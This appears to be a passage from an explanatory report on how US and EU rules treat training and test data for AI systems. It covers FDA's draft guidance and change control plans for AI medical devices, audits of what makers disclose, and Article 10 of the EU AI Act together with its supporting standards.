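A fixed coverage threshold means little unless the bins are also fixed. One image for each of the 1,728 combinations of stop-sign conditions gives 100% coverage. If a reviewer splits every level of rain, fog and glare in two, the same images cover only 12.5% of the combinations. A developer who has to reach 100% therefore has a reason to choose wide bins.

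Stefani and colleagues' partial solution is to make the bins narrower for parameters that matter more for safety. Somebody still has to decide how much each parameter matters, and Stefani and colleagues say that full coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

An authority could ask applicants to agree with it on the conditions, the bins, the exclusions and the number of samples per bin before they collect the data. It would then judge these choices before either side knew which of them the finished dataset would satisfy. Both aviation authorities already have a suitable occasion for this, since the FAA settles the form of the evidence project by project and EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid surprises late in certification. A carmaker could make the same agreement with its independent assessor, but no authority in the United States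 would require it.

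## Data requirements for medical devices and under EU law

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a neural network that reads medical scans. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many industries, includes requirements for data. Neither the FDA nor the AI Act sets a minimum dataset size.

### What FDA asks about training and test data

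FDA's main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It dates from January 2025, is marked "not for implementation", and contains only non-binding recommendations. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the second-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for the twelve months from October 2026. The final text may differ a good deal from the draft. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), FDA's commissioner plans to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, but he hasn't named them.

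Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that all AI algorithms are required to learn from data that reflects the intended patients (MedTech Dive, 2026). The draft doesn't go that far, but a maker that ignores it still has to convince FDA's reviewers that its device is safe and effective.

The FDA regards the model as part of how a device works, so it wants to know what data the model was trained on. One of its examples is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside every melanoma. A network trained on these photographs can learn to detect rulers, and the test won't expose the problem if the test photographs have the same rulers. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied had a similar shortcut. The table gives the main recommendations.

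| Subject | What the maker should provide or do |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical sites | Name every site, and generally take test data from sites that supplied no development data |
| Patient subgroups | Describe the patients by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and report results for each group |
| Reference labels | Explain how clinicians decided the true diagnosis, what they saw, how qualified they were and how much they disagreed |
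| Separation of datasets | Show which controls keep the test data away from the developers |
| Data cleaning | Remove faulty records from the training data, but process test data only as it would be in real use |
| Pretrained models | Name the dataset behind the pretrained model and explain how the maker obtained the model |

(The vocabulary differs again here. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* points out that FDA reserves "validation" for its regulatory meaning, which concerns the finished device. Data for comparing versions of a network is "tuning" data.)

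FDA's draft comes closest to giving a number when it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate for testing. Three sites are much better than one, but they are still a small sample. Suppose a device works badly at one hospital in five. The probability that three hospitals chosen at random would include none of the bad ones is 0.8³, or 51%. The maker would need to test at 14 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one where the device works badly.

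Subgroup results have a similar weakness when the groups are small. A test set of 1,000 patients might include 100 with the disease, of whom only ten are over 80. If a network detects nine of those ten, its measured detection rate for the group is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take roughly 140 patients over 80 with the disease. FDA recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, which would show this uncertainty, but the draft sets no minimum number of patients per group.

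The clinicians who supply reference labels can be wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a network that is always right scores 95%, while one that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%. FDA therefore asks makers to describe the uncertainty in the labels, and recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others decided. Differing definitions can also cause problems. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report.

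The recommendation on data cleaning would help with failures like the one in Thai clinics, where Google's eye-screening system rejected many of the nurses' photographs. A manufacturer that removed blurred photographs from its test set would get a good score but would not find out that its system rejects many photographs taken in clinics.

FDA also warns that patients and medical practice abroad may differ from those in the United States, and that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US test data than other devices. This affects many companies. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that nearly 58% of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 came from foreign companies.

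Much of the draft elaborates on ten principles of good machine learning practice. According to MedDeviceGuide, regulators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom first issued these principles jointly, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published an agreed final version in January 2025. Three of them directly concern datasets: the data should represent the intended patients, test data should be independent of training data, and the reference standard should suit its purpose. These three are too general for an assessor to fail a dataset on them alone.

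A maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model will find it hard to meet the request to name the pretraining dataset. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a paper FDA published in August 2026, which acknowledges that makers often have little information about the training data of such models. FDA is considering an assessment closer to the way hospitals credential doctors, with broad tests of knowledge and safety followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. This would rely on testing instead of knowledge of the training data. FDA's paper isn't guidance, and the agency hasn't committed to the idea.

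### Approving retraining in advance

Retraining a device's neural network changes the device, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker can make changes that FDA has approved beforehand without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reports that the final guidance came out in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025).

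A plan for modifying an AI-enabled device after it reaches the market lists the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making them and assesses their benefits and risks. For each change, the protocol must cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

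In a hypothetical example, a company sells a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. It plans to retrain the network twice a year with X-rays of adults from additional hospitals, taken on types of machine that FDA has already accepted. The plan specifies who labels the images and reserves test patients from hospitals that supply no training data. The company will release a new version only if that version detects at least 90% of cases overall and at least 85% in each listed subgroup. If a version reaches 92% overall but only 80% in patients over 80, the company keeps selling the old version. If a version meets both thresholds, the company can release it without a new application.

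Now suppose the maker buys 20,000 X-rays of children and wants to sell the retrained network for use on children too. The code and training procedure could be the same, but the device would be used on a new group of patients, in whom pneumonia can look different. This change falls outside the plan, so the maker needs a new application with test results from children.

The plan should also limit how many versions the maker may test. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Using new test patients each time doesn't solve this, because each version still has a 5% chance of passing. The maker could instead make the test stricter with each attempt.

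Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported having such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that manufacturers may have been unsure how to use these plans. The final guidance also appeared only in December 2024, too late to influence most of the applications.

### What makers disclose about their data

Hospitals that buy these devices can find out little about the data. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 691 devices. They found no reported study design for 323 (46.7%), no training sample size for 385 and no demographic information for 660 (95.5%). They give the share without a training sample size as 53.3%, but 385 of 691 is 55.7%.

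Demographic reporting shows some signs of improvement. Public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity for 15.5% of the 168 devices from 2024, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, which *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites. But that review found no demographic data for 77.9% of devices, while Lin and colleagues report 95.5% for almost the same number of devices. The two groups probably counted different things as demographic information, so comparisons between audits are rough.

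Evidence that a device helps patients is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers the devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and reports that 3 of the 1,357 had been tested on patient outcomes.

These audits rely on public documents, while FDA's reviewers see confidential applications, so FDA may still have seen a sample size that the public documents omit. But without it, a hospital with many elderly patients can't tell whether the test included people like them. FDA recommends in the draft that the device's labelling give the sources, sites and sample sizes of the development and test data. It should also give the demographics of the development data, the device's performance in important subgroups, such as age groups, and known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease with only a few training cases. If makers followed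 this recommendation, most of the gaps the audits found would close.

### Article 10 of the AI Act, term by term

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The table illustrates what the article's main terms could mean for the same pneumonia network, now intended for adults in European hospitals.

| Wording in Article 10 | Possible reading for the pneumonia network | What the wording leaves open |
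| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | Chest X-rays of adults, from machines like those in the hospitals | How similar the machines must be |
| Sufficiently representative | A mix of ages and diagnoses close to that in the hospitals | How close |
| Free of errors, "to the best extent possible" | Correct labels, with checks by a second radiologist | How many rounds of checking are enough |
| Complete "in view of the intended purpose" | Examples of every group of patients named in the purpose | How finely to divide the groups, and how many examples each needs |

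The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act required datasets to be free of errors and complete, without qualification, which no large dataset could satisfy. In June 2023 the European Parliament preferred "appropriately vetted for errors", according to Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*. The final law requires datasets to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". Parliament's version would have been easier to apply, because an assessor can check whether somebody vetted the data. Taken literally, the final wording sets no limit on checking, since a company can always pay for another round. Even the careful relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues left some visible objects unmarked. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction confirms that these quality requirements cover labels as well as images, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

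The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops the system) specifies. A provider that has no X-rays of pregnant women can exclude these patients from the intended purpose, and the same dataset may then be complete. This exclusion is like removing fog from a car's operational design domain (ODD), and it protects patients only if hospitals respect the limit.

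Article 10 of the AI Act also requires data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A company selling in both the EU and the US may therefore need European data for the Act and American data for the FDA. It can combine several datasets to satisfy the Act, since each dataset doesn't need to have every required property.

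The Article is more concrete about governance practices than about data quality. Providers must record the origin of the data, state their assumptions about what it represents, assess how much they need, examine it for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps and how to address them. But the Article doesn't explicitly require test images to come from different patients or hospitals than the training images. The Act mentions independent evaluation only in its definition of testing data.

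The legal text is more reliable than the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which describes datasets that are "free of errors" without the Article's qualification. The summary also states that the requirements apply to all datasets even where no training takes place, but in that case the Article applies them only to test data. The Commission notes that its summaries aren't binding.

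The technical documentation listed in Annex IV includes datasheets on the training data, which describe its origin, scope and main characteristics, how the provider selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it. The provider also has to describe the test data, keep signed and dated test reports, and explain its use of pretrained systems from other companies. This would give an assessor most of the record described earlier for a single stop-sign image, but for the dataset as a whole rather than for each image. Like FDA's change control plan, the documentation can include changes planned in advance, and a planned change that the initial assessment covered doesn't later count as a substantial modification.

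### Which products the Act covers, and when

Article 10 applies directly to two groups of systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second is products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment differently. It amends the existing laws for these sectors so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. EASA's proposed specifications for aviation are an example. The substance of Article 10 would therefore apply to a carmaker's stop-sign detector only if the Commission adds it to the vehicle rules.

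The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The new dates still stood in early October 2026. The Omnibus barely changed the data requirements. It deleted paragraph 5 of Article 10, which let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, and added a reference to a new Article 4a on the subject.

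### Turning the terms into measures

The Act relies on European standards for technical detail. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

The standard intended for Article 10 is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. It will define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Work began in September 2024, and the prefix "pr" marks it as a draft. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a standard on quality management for the AI Act published in 2026, but the only document on data among the major published items it lists is a technical report from 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the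 European context* (2024) helps readers find the relevant rules and standards by mapping them, but gives no presumption of compliance.

James Davenport, who leads the working group behind the data standard, outlined it in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. He lists sections on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use. The section on use covers the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably goes beyond removing duplicate files, because two X-rays of the same patient are different files but hardly independent evidence. The section could fill the gap that Article 10 leaves.

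Four parts of the international ISO/IEC 5259 series date from 2024, but their European adoption was still at the draft stage that November. Part 1 explains the vocabulary. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) sets out data quality measures. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) covers data quality management and explicitly defines no detailed methods or metrics. Part 4 sets out processes, including labelling.

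Data-quality measures are typically ratios, so they depend heavily on the choice of denominator. If a dataset has 10,000 X-rays with eight fields each, and 78,400 of the 80,000 fields have a value, it is 98% complete. The same dataset is only 75% complete if the intended purpose covers twelve combinations of age group and machine and the dataset has images for nine of them. The Act refers to the intended purpose, so the second figure is closer to what it requires, but that figure depends on someone having listed the right twelve combinations.

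### Workable flexibility or an undefined duty

The case for open wording is that the Act covers systems as different as pneumonia detectors and recruitment tools, and any fixed minimum would be too low for some and needlessly high for others. Even among pneumonia detectors, the number of images needed depends on the network. If the Act set a minimum, companies would also aim for it.

The objection is that a provider can't know in advance whether it complies. Suppose 20% of the pneumonia patients in the intended hospitals are over 80, but only 5% of those in the test set are. One assessor rejects the data as unrepresentative. Another accepts it because the 5% amounts to 400 people and the network detected pneumonia in 90% of them, plus or minus three percentage points. Both can use the text of the law to defend their decision. A provider that guesses wrong risks a fine of up to €15 million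 or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Standards may not settle every such question. Davenport says his group wasn't writing a standard for the old paragraph 5, partly because it gave a permission rather than a duty, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". He also asked for help with measures of bias. "Sufficiently representative" is easier to standardise, since statisticians can at least calculate how precisely a sample measures performance in each group. The second assessor's approach is better for safety because it involves checking whether the data can reveal a failure in the people at risk. A standard could require this check without setting one sample size for every product.

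Open wording also works better when a company can get an answer from the regulator before it collects the data. FDA encourages makers to ask for feedback on proposed data sources, including foreign ones, before they apply. In the EU, an independent body examines a high-risk medical device before sale, so it will at least question the maker's reading of "sufficiently". For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself and, unless an authority investigates later, decides whether the data it chose was representative enough.
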